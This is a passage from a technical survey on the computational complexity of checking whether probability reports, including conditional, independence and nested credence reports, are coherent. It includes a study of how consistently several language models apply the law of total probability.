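In betting terms, a conditional report is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if A and B are both true and nothing if only B is true. If B is false, the buyer gets the price back. The opponent uses the list above to sell the reporter a ticket on A for 0.7 and seven tenths of a ticket on B for 0.35, and to buy a ticket on A given B from the reporter for 0.3. The reporter loses 1.05 if neither claim is true and 0.05 in each of the other three worlds.

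The incoherence distance takes slightly more work to compute. If the conditional probability may move by t, the condition P(A and B) ≤ (0.3 + t) × P(B) multiplies t by unknown weights, so it is linear only when t is fixed. A solver can therefore test one value of t at a time, halving the remaining range with each test. Here the distance is about 0.023, while the opponent's guaranteed profit is about 0.019 per unit staked. The two no longer match because a conditional bet is called off when B is false.

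### Conditions with probability zero

Multiplying out the quotient lets contradictory conditional probabilities pass when the condition has probability zero. Suppose a system gives probability 0 to the referee's coin landing on its edge but, conditional on that outcome, gives 0.9 to both "the referee will toss again" and "the referee will not toss again". Both equations reduce to 0 = 0, so the linear program accepts the list. It would accept the two conditional answers even without the report of 0, since a distribution can assign probability 0 to that outcome. This matters in practice because a system that rounds to two decimals reports 0 for anything below 0.005.

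Papers differ on how to treat P(A | B) when P(B) is 0. *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) sets it to 1, which rejects the contradictory answers about the coin but would also reject a sensible pair such as 0.9 and 0.1. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (Bläser, Dörfler and van der Zander, 2025) leaves it undefined.

De Finetti strengthened the definition of coherence. *Some Results on Generalized Coherence of Conditional Probability Bounds*, by Biazzo, Gilio and Sanfilippo, states the stronger definition as a condition on bets. An opponent selects any of the reports and any stakes, and we ignore the worlds where all the selected bets are off. The list is coherent if, for every such choice, the reporter at least breaks even in one of the remaining worlds. In the coin example, the opponent sells the reporter both conditional tickets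 for a total of 1.8. If the coin lands on its edge, exactly one ticket pays 1 and the reporter loses 0.8. Otherwise both bets are off and the reporter gets the money back. The list violates conditional coherence because the reporter loses in every world that we don't ignore. This is not an ordinary Dutch book, because the reporter usually loses nothing.

The definition covers every selection of reports, which would mean solving a very large number of linear systems. Biazzo and her co-authors give a theorem that reduces the check to a short sequence:

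1. Consider only the worlds where at least one report's condition is true. (A report without a condition counts as having one that is always true.) Look for weights on these worlds that add up to 1 and match the reports. If there are none, the list is incoherent.
2. For each condition, find the highest probability it can have in any solution. If all these values are positive, the list is coherent.
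3. Otherwise, keep only the reports whose conditions always get probability 0, and return to step 1 with those reports alone.

In the coin example, the first round succeeds by putting all the weight on worlds where the coin lands flat. The highest possible probability of the coin landing on its edge is 0, so both conditional reports go to the second round. That round considers only worlds where the coin lands on its edge, and it fails because no distribution can give 0.9 to both a claim and its negation. It would have succeeded if the reports had been 0.9 and 0.1.

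Each round removes at least one report, because some condition is true in any world that carries weight, so a list of k reports needs at most k rounds. The theorem is about lower limits on conditional probabilities, but it also covers exact reports, because P(A | B) = 0.3 is equivalent to lower limits of 0.3 on A given B and 0.7 on "not A" given B.

The stronger definition does not raise the complexity class of the check, which Biazzo and colleagues describe as NP-complete. A certificate of coherence can list one small distribution for each round. Finding the exact range that a further conditional probability could take is complete for FP^NP, the class of functions that an algorithm can compute in polynomial time using a solver for NP problems. In *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence*, Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues relate this kind of reasoning to ordinary probabilistic logic combined with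 ideas from default reasoning, which deals with rules such as "birds normally fly".

The systems can be larger than for plain reports, because each conditional claim can be true, false or off. Three conditional reports can produce 26 patterns, not counting the one where every bet is off. Many are redundant. Biazzo and colleagues showed that 3 or 4 patterns are enough to decide coherence in one family of three reports, where between 4 and 18 are logically possible.

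### When unknowns multiply

The check remains linear when it multiplies reported numbers. For example, if a system gives A a probability of 0.8 and C given A a probability of 0.9, then "A and C" must have a probability of 0.72. The check becomes harder when a statement involves the product of two probabilities that the system has not reported.

Two claims are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so that learning one does not change the probability of the other. If the system also reports 0.5 for A, the equation becomes P(A and B) = 0.5 × P(B), which is linear. If it reports neither probability, both factors are sums of unknown weights. Let w₁ be the weight of the world where both claims are true, w₂ where only A is, w₃ where only B is, and w₄ where neither is. Independence then amounts to

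w₁ × w₄ = w₂ × w₃.

Comparing two conditional probabilities has the same effect. The statement that A given B is at least as probable as C given D becomes

P(A and B) × P(D) ≥ P(C and D) × P(B).

Linear programming relies on any mixture of two solutions also being a solution. This fails for independence claims, which require the probability of "A and B" to equal the product of the probabilities of A and B. For example, A and B are trivially independent if both are certainly true or both are certainly false. In an equal mixture of these two distributions, each claim has probability 0.5, but "A and B" also has probability 0.5, while independence requires 0.25.

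Products of probabilities can also force a probability to be irrational, so that no fraction or finite decimal equals it. In an example by Mossé and colleagues, "A and B" is exactly as probable as its negation, and A given B is exactly as probable as B. The first statement gives "A and B" a probability of 1/2. The second implies that P(A and B) = P(B) × P(B), so P(B) = 1/√2, or about 0.7071. Any finite decimal that the system reported for B would make the list incoherent, even 0.7071, which is off by less than 0.00001.

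Even when all the weights are fractions, they can be too long to write out. Suppose A₀ has probability 1/2. For each step i, let Bᵢ be independent of Aᵢ and have the same probability, and let Aᵢ₊₁ be exactly as probable as "Aᵢ and Bᵢ". Each step squares the probability, so after ten steps it is 1/2¹⁰²⁴. Thirty steps take about ninety statements and give a probability whose denominator has more than a billion binary digits.

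The number of worlds, by contrast, stays small. If a distribution satisfies the list, the probabilities it gives to the formulas mentioned form a plain list. The small-model property then gives a distribution that matches those probabilities and uses at most one more world than there are formulas. All the products keep their values, so this distribution also satisfies the original list. A coherent list with independence claims therefore has a certificate with few worlds, but it may have none with short weights.

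### Between NP and PSPACE

Fagin and colleagues extended their logic with products of probabilities so that it could express conditional probabilities. Bläser and colleagues recount that Fagin's group proved that deciding whether a distribution can satisfy such a statement is NP-hard and can be done in polynomial memory. Mossé and colleagues settled the problem's exact complexity by showing that it is ∃R-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. They also showed that the problem is already ∃R-complete for a language that can only compare conditional probabilities, without explicit arithmetic.

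The problem is in ∃R because of the bound on the number of worlds. We can guess which worlds have positive weight, assign each an unknown, and write the statements as polynomial conditions on these few unknowns. The guess is allowed because any problem that such guessing can translate into a problem in ∃R is also in ∃R.

To prove hardness, Mossé and colleagues start from a known ∃R-complete problem with unknowns x₁ to xₙ between 1/2 and 2, where every equation has the form xᵢ + xⱼ = xₖ or xᵢ × xⱼ = 1. They represent each unknown xᵢ by a claim with probability xᵢ/(2n), which lies between 1/(4n) and 1/n. For a product, they require the two claims to be independent and their conjunction to have probability 1/(4n²). For a sum, they add two mutually exclusive claims with the same probabilities as the claims for xᵢ and xⱼ, and require the disjunction of the added claims to be as probable as the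 claim for xₖ. They use a set of equally probable, mutually exclusive claims to define constants such as 1/(4n²).

The equations x × y = 1 and x + x = y have the solution x = 1/√2 and y = √2. With n = 2, the claims X and Y have probabilities of about 0.177 and 0.354, and "X and Y" has probability 1/16. Two mutually exclusive claims, each as probable as X, together have the probability of Y. The list is coherent because the equations have a solution in the permitted range. If the second equation were x + x = x, then x would have to be 0, which is outside the range, so the list would be incoherent.

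Fagin and colleagues proved only that the problem is in PSPACE when statements combine different conditional probabilities. Some surveys say otherwise. Finger, for example, describes the problem as PSPACE-complete and credits the result to Fagin and colleagues. If it were PSPACE-complete, the result of Mossé and colleagues would imply that ∃R and PSPACE are equal, which is an open question. In *A Logic with Conditional Probability Operators*, Doder, Marinković and colleagues (2010) correctly claim only what they prove, which is that their logic of linear combinations of conditional probabilities is in PSPACE.

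Mossé and colleagues mainly asked whether causal claims make the problem harder, and found that they do not. A causal claim concerns what would happen if someone intervened, for example by making every patient take a drug. The problem is NP-complete with sums of probabilities and ∃R-complete with products, whether or not the statements include interventions.

A Bayesian network can also express independence claims. It is a graph with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly, and missing arrows stand for independence. Bläser and colleagues proved that the check is ∃R-hard when the input includes such a graph, even if every statement only compares the probabilities of two formulas. Their proof uses variables with no arrows between them, so the probability of a conjunction is the product of the variables' probabilities. An equation such as x × x = 1 needs two independent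 factors, and a variable isn't independent of itself, so they give each variable a separate copy with the same probability.

### What ∃R-hardness means for a checker

∃R is often called the real-number counterpart of NP. Mossé and colleagues cite a result by Erickson, van der Hoog and Miltzow that a problem is in ∃R exactly when an idealised machine that stores exact real numbers can quickly verify its yes answers. Ordinary computers have no such memory, so an evaluator who receives a list of worlds with rounded weights can confirm only that the statements nearly hold.

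A solver for plain lists combines a linear program with a search for useful worlds, and mature software exists for both. Independence claims add products of unknowns, which turn the linear program into a system of polynomial equations. Exact methods always reach an answer, but their running time grows steeply with the number of unknowns. Numerical methods are faster and often find weights that satisfy every statement to within rounding. If they find none, the list may still be coherent, because a search through a curved set of solutions can stop at a point that is only locally best.

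Evaluators can often avoid the problem by also asking for the probability of one of the two claims, which makes the independence condition linear. If they allow for rounding, P(A) is only known to lie between, say, 0.495 and 0.505, so the condition again multiplies two unknowns. But P(A and B) must still lie between 0.495 × P(B) and 0.505 × P(B), and these bounds are linear. A list that fails them is incoherent by more than rounding can explain, though a list that passes may still contain a small violation.

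### Sums over many claims

Statisticians often write sums over all the values of several variables. With thirty yes-or-no variables, one summation sign stands for more than a billion terms. Bläser and colleagues studied what happens when statements can use summation signs without writing out the terms, and what changes when the distribution can give positive probability to only a limited number of worlds.

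| Statements allowed | Sums written out | Compact sums | Compact sums, few worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| With products | ∃R-complete | succ-∃R-complete | ∃R^Σ-complete |

Without products, a compact sum is still a single linear equation, so few worlds are enough. The extra computation is in finding its coefficients, which requires counting how many of the terms are true in a given world. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of a possibly enormous number of cases have some property, and NP^PP is NP with access to a solver for such problems.

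When statements can multiply probabilities, one short statement can require a huge number of worlds. An example is the statement that the squares of P(x₁, …, x₃₀) − 1/2³⁰, summed over all combinations of thirty binary variables, total zero. Every square must then be zero, so each of the billion combinations has the same positive probability, and no small certificate exists. The complexity class succ-∃R covers compressed descriptions of polynomial systems with exponentially many unknowns. It contains every problem solvable by guessing an exponentially long certificate and checking it in exponential time.

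Limiting the number of worlds brings the problem back into PSPACE. The class ∃R^Σ extends ∃R with compact sums but keeps the number of unknowns polynomial. James Renegar's algorithm can then decide in polynomial memory whether the system has a solution, even if the system has exponentially many terms. However, a checker limited to a thousand worlds would reject the statement about thirty variables, which is coherent but needs a distribution over more worlds.

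The check is also easier if the system supplies a complete Bayesian network, with a table of conditional probabilities for every variable. The network then fixes the distribution, and the evaluator only has to compute whether the statements are true of it. Bläser and colleagues show that this problem is in P^PP, meaning it can be solved in polynomial time with access to a solver for counting problems, even when the statements contain products and compact sums.

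### Testing the law of total probability

A familiar rule combines a sum with products. If exactly one of several possibilities z must be true, the law of total probability requires

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where the sum runs over the possibilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether language models obey it when they have to infer z from evidence. The motivation was Scientist AI, a proposal by the research organisation LawZero for a system that predicts but does not act. Its training penalises inconsistent probabilities for hidden explanations, and it can answer a question either directly or by averaging over such explanations. Potash asked whether current models are already consistent without this training.

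One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. The prompt contains reports from three news sources, the record of each source's earlier reports, and the accuracy of "careful" and "careless" sources. The correct probability that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model estimated each of these probabilities in a separate session.

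Potash asked for every quantity as a number, so the check is only arithmetic, even though the law of total probability contains products. The check also finds any incoherence in the answers to this set of questions. If the probabilities of the possibilities add up to 1, then P(z) × P(X | z) determines the weight of every world, and only the direct answer for X can still be inconsistent with the rest. The ∃R-hard case would arise if the answers contained no numbers, only claims that X was more likely under one possibility than under another, or that two sources were independent.

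Potash used four families of items:

- **Source** items ask about a claim on which several sources have reported.
- **Diagnostic** items contain an inspection log, and the hidden possibility is which of three faults a machine has.
- **Causal** items contain a table of counts and ask what would happen under an intervention. The model's answer should equal an average over a third factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.
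- **HoVer** items come from a data set of claims that combine several facts. Potash had a language model split each claim into parts and invent new names, so that the models under test couldn't answer from memory.

All items except the causal ones came in two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses phrases such as "usually". The study used the items' exact correct answers to measure accuracy separately from coherence. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

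The residual is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts. The log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). A residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and to much less near 0% or 100%.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
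| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculated answers by less than two percentage points on average. The difference between these two models was not statistically significant.

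A residual can arise because a model's judgements conflict or merely because its answers change with the wording. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Residuals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for an item show a conflict that persists across wordings, whereas residuals of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 average to zero. The method treats each residual as a fixed value for the item plus random noise, and estimates the variance of the noise, σ², from the differences between wordings. It then squares each item's average residual, takes the mean of these squares, and subtracts σ²/3, the variance that noise alone would leave in an average of three. The square root of the result is the persistent incoherence.

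Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual and similar noise, but Gemini's persistent incoherence is 0.28 and GLM's is 0.11, with an interval that includes zero. Averaging several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave most of Gemini's. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. A fixed correction would not help most of the models, because their errors differ in direction from item to item. The intervals are wide because these estimates come from only 57 items.

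Residuals were close to zero on source and diagnostic items that stated every probability. They were largest on HoVer items with verbal descriptions, at 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Vague wording cannot fully explain this, because the same two models had residuals of only 0.11 and 0.075 on diagnostic items with verbal descriptions. HoVer items also require the model to combine several uncertain facts. Nearly all answers on the causal items were consistent. DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake, on the same item about battery charging. They gave the rate observed among batteries charged a certain way instead of the rate that would result from charging all batteries that way.

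In every model, answers with larger residuals tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with residuals of at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Residuals can therefore be used to detect likely errors without an answer key, but not to identify which answer is wrong. When answers conflicted, the direct one was usually worse for Gemini, and the calculated one was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek.

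Longer reasoning did not make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, but the models differ in many other ways, and Potash could not run them all at the same effort setting. Comparing different wordings of the same question is more informative because it holds the model and the difficulty constant. Answers to the wording that led to more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 and intervals that included zero for all seven models.

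## Credences about credences with nothing tying the levels together

Every report so far has been about something outside the system, such as rain or a share price. A nested report is about the system's own credences, so each world must specify those too. The usual approach is to define a world as a truth value for each basic claim together with a distribution over worlds, which represents the credences the system has if that world is the actual one.

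In this semantics, "Cr(F) is at least s" is true in a world if that world's distribution gives a total weight of at least s to the worlds where F is true. F can itself be a statement about credences. Kokkinis gives the example of someone who is at least 80% sure that a coin is counterfeit, where "counterfeit" means it lands tails with probability at least 0.6. A list of nested reports is coherent if some model of this kind contains a world where all the reports are true.

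The first section described a system that has a credence of 0.9 in A, is 70% sure that its credence in A is 0.8, and puts the other 30% on its credence being 0.5. Four worlds are enough to make these reports true together. Each row of the table shows how one world distributes its weight.

| World | A | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
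| 1 | true | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | true | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | true | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | false | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In *Reasoning with Probabilities*, Pacuit and Sack (2009) draw such models as diagrams. An arrow leads from each world to every world it gives weight to, and the labels on the arrows leaving a world add up to 1.

To evaluate Cr(Cr(A) = 0.8) = 0.7 in world 1, we start with the innermost claim, A, which is true in worlds 1, 2 and 3. This gives the credences in the last column, where "Cr(A) = 0.8" is true only in world 2. World 1 gives world 2 a weight of 0.7, so the nested report is true in world 1. World 1 also gives worlds 3 and 4 a combined weight of 0.3, so the report about 0.5 is true there too.

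Deeper reports work the same way. Suppose the system adds that it is 30% sure of being certain that its credence in A is 0.5. In worlds 3 and 4, it gives probability only to those two worlds, so it is certain that its credence in A is 0.5. In world 2, it gives that claim a probability of only 0.2. In world 1, it gives worlds 3 and 4 a combined probability of 0.3, so this report is true as well.

### How little this forbids

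World 1 gives itself no weight. The system there has a credence of 0.9 in A and is certain that its credence is something else. The semantics allows even larger mistakes. Suppose a system reports that it has a credence of 0.9 in A and that it is certain its credence in A is 0.1. In one model of these reports, the starting world gives 0.9 to a world where A is true and 0.1 to a world where A is false. Each of those two worlds gives 0.1 to the world where A is true and 0.9 to the world where A is false. The system's credence in A is therefore 0.1 in each of them, which makes both reports true in the starting world.

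A system can be wrong about its own credences and still pass the coherence check, because under this semantics that error is an ordinary factual mistake, like being wrong about the weather. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a system knows its own credences.

Credences within a level can still conflict. A system that is 70% sure its credence in A is 0.8 and 60% sure it is 0.5 is incoherent, because its credence can't have both values and the two probabilities add up to 1.3.

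The semantics also rules out doubts about one's own coherence, because the credences in every world form a proper probability distribution. Kokkinis includes a matching rule of inference, which gives probability 1 to anything that is true in every world of every model. The system that gave A a probability of 0.7, B 0.6, and "A and B" 0.2 may truthfully report that it is almost certain these are its credences. The only coherent probability it could give is 0, since no distribution has these three values.

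This is a drawback for an evaluator, because language models often give incoherent answers and it would be useful for them to recognise when they do. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking about outputs instead of credences. "I will answer 0.2 when asked about A and B" is a basic claim about a piece of text. It can be true in a world whatever that world's distribution is, so a system can predict its own incoherent answers without becoming incoherent at the next level.

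### Building a model one world at a time

Kokkinis proved that the coherence problem is NP-complete without nesting and PSPACE-complete with unlimited nesting. The upper bound for nested formulas comes from a tableau procedure, a systematic attempt to build a model. A list of reports counts as one formula whose parts are joined by "and". Let L be the number of symbols in this formula, counting each credence operator as one symbol. The procedure works as follows:

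1. Write down what must be true in the starting world. Break up every "and", "or" and "not" until only basic claims and statements of the form "Cr(F) is at least s" or "Cr(F) is less than s" remain. An "or" requires a choice between alternatives.
2. Reject the world if some basic claim would have to be both true and false. If there is no such conflict and no credence statement remains, accept the world.
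3. Otherwise, collect the formulas inside the credence statements. Each combination of true and false for these formulas describes a possible successor world. Guess at most L successors with positive weight, and guess their weights, which must add up to 1.
4. For each credence statement, add up the weights of the successors where its formula should be true, and compare the total with the required number.
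5. Go to each successor in turn and repeat the procedure from step 1, with its combination as the new list of requirements. Accept the current world if every successor passes.

L successors are enough because the conditions in step 4 are linear, so the small-model property for plain lists applies to each world separately, as does the bound on the length of the weights.

For the system with a credence of 0.9 in A, the formulas inside the credence statements are A, "Cr(A) = 0.8" and "Cr(A) = 0.5". They have eight combinations, of which the procedure can guess these three:

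| A | Cr(A) = 0.8 | Cr(A) = 0.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | 0.7 |
| true | false | true | 0.2 |
| false | false | true | 0.1 |

The weights give the required totals of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The procedure then visits the first successor, which must have a credence of 0.8 in A. It guesses a weight of 0.8 for a world where A is true and 0.2 for one where A is false. These worlds have no further requirements, so it accepts them and moves on to the second successor.

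The incoherent system that gives 70% to the statement that A's probability is 0.8 and 60% to the statement that it is 0.5 shows why the procedure has to visit the successors. Step 4 alone would accept weights of 0.3 for a world where both statements are true, 0.4 for one where only the first is, and 0.3 for one where only the second is. But when the procedure visits the world where both are true, it finds no suitable distribution, because none can give A two different probabilities. Every choice of weights puts at least 0.3 on worlds of this kind, so the procedure rejects the list.

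Each visit to a successor removes one level of nesting. At any moment, the procedure only has to store the chain of worlds from the starting world to the current one, along with each world's weights and requirements. After it accepts a successor, it can erase everything about that successor and reuse the memory for the next. Trying the guesses adds little memory, because a computer can try them one after another in the same space. The procedure therefore needs only a polynomial amount of memory, although it may visit exponentially many worlds. Kokkinis shows that a coherent formula always has a model with at most 2ᴸ worlds.

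### Why unlimited nesting is PSPACE-hard

To prove hardness, Kokkinis starts from modal logic, which adds "necessarily" to ordinary logic. A model in modal logic is a set of worlds connected by arrows, and "necessarily F" is true in a world if F is true in every world its arrows lead to. In models of the modal logic D, each world has at least one arrow leaving it. Deciding whether a given formula is true in some world of some D model is PSPACE-complete.

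The translation replaces each "necessarily" with "with probability 1". If a formula of D is true in some world of a model, it is also true in some world of a finite model. For each world of the finite model, we give equal weight to the worlds its outgoing arrows reach, so if there are three, each gets 1/3. These weights are all positive, so a formula has probability 1 exactly when it is true in all the worlds reached. The translated formula is therefore true in the same world as the original.

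Conversely, suppose the translated formula is true in some world of a model with finitely many worlds. We draw an arrow from each world to every world to which it gives positive weight. The weights add up to 1, so at least one arrow leaves each world, as D requires. "Probability 1" again means the same as "true wherever the arrows lead", so the original formula is true in that world too.

The proof wouldn't work if worlds could have no arrows, as in the basic modal logic K. In a world without arrows, "necessarily A" and "necessarily not A" are both true, because no arrow leads to a world where A or "not A" is false. But no probability distribution can give both A and "not A" a probability of 1.

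The formulas in this proof contain no probability other than 1, so the difficulty comes from the nesting and not from the numbers. A small game shows how. One player sets x to true or false, then another player sets y, and the second player wins if x and y differ. The following statements describe a winning strategy for the second player:

- The credence in x is 0.5, so some successors have x true and others have x false.
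- In every successor, the credence in y is 0 or 1, which amounts to choosing one value for y, and x keeps its value in the worlds after that.
- In all the worlds after that, x and y differ.

These statements are coherent because the second player can see x and then set y to the opposite value. They become incoherent if we reverse the order of the moves, because the second player must then choose y first, and x will match it in one of the two cases. Longer formulas describe games with many alternating moves, and deciding who wins those games is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem.

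The game also shows why the argument for NP fails. Suppose the first player makes all the moves, setting thirty claims one after another, and each claim keeps its value. The length of the game's formula grows roughly with the square of the number of moves, but the model's last level must contain a separate world for each of the 2³⁰ outcomes, so a certificate that lists the worlds would have more than a billion entries.

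Fagin and Halpern sketched the tableau method in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994). Kokkinis credits them with the idea and gives a full proof. Schröder and Pattinson had obtained the same bound before Kokkinis, using a general method for many modal logics, in *PSPACE Bounds for Rank-1 Modal Logics* (2007). They gave a different proof in *Shallow Models for Non-Iterative Modal Logics* (2008), which needs a small-model property only for a single level of the logic and then joins the small models for each level into a tree.

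Kokkinis's procedure also works for languages richer than ordinary logic, such as justification logic, where a formula can state that a particular newspaper report is a reason to believe A. A system could then give one probability to the newspaper justifying A and another to a neighbour's remark justifying it. Without nesting, adding such formulas raises the coherence problem from NP-complete to complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class between NP and PSPACE. With unlimited nesting, the problem is PSPACE-complete whether or not the language includes them.

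### Questionnaires with a fixed number of levels

Real questionnaires nest credences only a few levels deep. The question "How sure are you that your credence in A is above 0.8?" has depth two, and an evaluator would rarely have reason to go beyond depth three. The problem remains NP-complete for any fixed depth k.

The tableau procedure shows why. The starting world needs at most L successors, each of those needs at most L more, and so on for k levels. The number of worlds is therefore at most

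1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ.

When k is fixed, this bound is polynomial in L, so a certificate can list the entire model. If k can grow with the formula, the exponent grows too and the bound is no longer polynomial. Schröder and Pattinson published this result for fixed depth in 2008, extending Halpern's earlier work on ordinary modal logics. Their proof also covers several other measures of uncertainty, including upper probabilities, where each world has a set of distributions and an event's upper probability is the largest probability that any of them gives it.

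For a formula with 100 symbols, the bound is 10,101 worlds at depth two and more than a million at depth three. Questionnaires usually need far fewer. Suppose a list has 100 reports of depth one or two, and the nested ones concern the system's credences in 20 different claims. The starting world needs at most 101 successors. Only the credences in the 20 claims matter in each successor, and 21 worlds are enough to reproduce them. The model therefore has at most 1 + 101 + 101 × 21 = 2,223 worlds.

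Finding such a model takes two stages. The first determines which combinations of inner statements are possible by running the kind of coherence check described in earlier sections on each combination. The second treats the inner statements as basic claims and checks the outer reports as a plain list, allowing only the possible combinations.

An evaluator might ask a system for its credence in A and then for the probability that this credence lies in each of ten ranges, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. Suppose each boundary value belongs to only one range, so the credence could lie in any of the ranges but not in two at once. The system's answers are then coherent as long as the ten probabilities add up to 1, whatever number from 0 to 1 it gives as its credence in A.

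The first stage matters once the claims are linked. If the evaluator asks for ranges for A, B and "A and B", there are 1,000 combinations, some of them impossible. For example, if A is between 0.7 and 0.8 and B is between 0.6 and 0.7, then "A and B" must be at least 0.3, so it cannot lie between 0.1 and 0.2. The second stage is a linear program with one unknown for each possible combination, or up to four per combination if the questionnaire also asks how the ranges relate to the truth of A and B. A computer can solve this quickly, but each further claim multiplies the number of combinations by ten. With dozens of linked claims, the evaluator would need something like column generation, where the search for a useful world also checks that the AI's credences in that world are coherent.

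Schröder and Pattinson also show that some additional rules leave these complexity results unchanged. One such rule requires a system to give every true claim a credence of at least some fixed number, such as 0.01. Under this rule, a system whose credence in A is 0.9 can't coherently be certain that its credence in A is 0.1, because it must give some credence (for example, at least 0.01) to the true claim that its credence in A is 0.9.

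### Several systems reporting on each other

Nested reports also arise when one system estimates what another believes. Fagin and Halpern designed their framework for this situation. Each world gives each agent a probability distribution and a set of worlds the agent considers possible. An agent knows F if F is true in all of those worlds. Perry explains in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge* that the distribution doesn't have to cover every world the agent considers possible, and that some sets of worlds may not be assigned a probability.

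Pacuit and Sack illustrate this freedom with an example from Fagin and Halpern. One agent receives a bit, 0 or 1, then tosses a fair coin and looks at the result. It performs action s if the coin matches the bit (heads with 1, tails with 0) and a different action otherwise. A second agent watches but sees neither the bit nor the coin, and has no information about how the bit was chosen. How probable is s for the second agent before the action?

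There are at least three ways to model the situation. If one distribution covers all four outcomes, heads has a probability of 0.5 but s has none, because its probability would depend on that of the bit. If there is a separate distribution for each value of the bit, s has a probability of 0.5 in both. If each distribution covers only the actual outcome, s has a probability of either 0 or 1, and the second agent doesn't know which.

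Fagin and Halpern list several optional conditions on the distributions. Perry describes five of them, each of which corresponds to an axiom or rules out missing probabilities.

| Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CONS | An agent's distribution covers only worlds the agent considers possible | If an agent knows something, its credence in it is 1 |
| OBJ | All agents have the same distribution in any given world | Agents agree on every probability |
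| SDP | An agent's distribution is the same in all the worlds it considers possible | Agents know their own credences |
| UNIF | An agent's distribution is the same in all the worlds that the distribution covers | Agents are certain of their own credences |
| MEAS | The set of worlds where a formula is true always has a probability | No probabilities are missing |

All three models of the coin example satisfy CONS. The first also satisfies SDP, but it fails MEAS because s has no probability. The other two satisfy UNIF and MEAS but not SDP, since the second agent considers more than one distribution possible. Kokkinis's semantics corresponds to the single-agent case with no knowledge operator and with MEAS as the only condition.

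The basic problem stays in PSPACE when more systems are added. The tableau procedure can guess a separate set of successors for each system at each world, and it still needs to store only one chain of worlds at a time.

Nested reports from a single system are much easier to check if the system must be certain of its own credences, as the next section explains. Something similar holds for ordinary logics of belief. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) reports that satisfiability for one agent who always knows what it believes is exactly as hard as satisfiability for propositional logic. With several such agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

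Being certain of its own credences doesn't limit how wrong a system can be about another system's. Suppose X has a credence of 0.9 in A, and X is certain that Y is certain that X's credence in A is 0.2. Both systems can still be certain of their own credences, because X only believes that Y is mistaken about X. The third level therefore contains information that the first does not, and further levels that alternate between X and Y can add more.

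This is enough to adapt the hardness proof. We take a formula of D and replace "necessarily" with "X is certain that" at the first level of nesting, "Y is certain that" at the second, X again at the third, and so on. Suppose the original formula is true at the root of a tree of worlds. We let X's distribution at the root spread its weight over the root's children. At each child, Y's distribution spreads its weight over that child's children, while X keeps its distribution from the root. One level further down, Y keeps its distribution and X gets a new one.

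Both systems are certain of their own credences in this model, because each distribution stays the same in every world it gives weight to. (At the root, Y can put all its weight on the root itself, and the tree can end the same way.) Yet each level of the formula refers to the system whose distribution has just changed, so the formula can describe the whole tree. The translation back to D works as before, with arrows following X's weights at odd levels and Y's at even levels. With two systems, the problem therefore stays PSPACE-hard even if each is certain of its own credences.

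Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2026), in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic*, point out that an inequality in Fagin and Halpern's language can refer to only one agent. The language can state that X and Y both have a credence of 0.7, but it can't state that their credences are equal without giving the number. In the paper's new logic, statements can compare agents and multiply probabilities. For example, a bidding agent might give a probability of at least 0.7 to a rival knowing that an item is rare.

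Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár found that the problem is PSPACE-complete even with products of probabilities, for models where each world leads to only finitely many others. Their procedure also visits worlds one at a time, but it solves polynomial rather than linear inequalities at each. They identified parts of the language for which the problem takes only polynomial time. These parts can compare two probabilities but cannot state a threshold such as 0.7, so they are of limited use for numerical reports. Their logic does not allow one probability operator inside another, so it covers what an agent knows about probabilities, and how probable it is that an agent knows something, but not credences about credences.

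### Common knowledge

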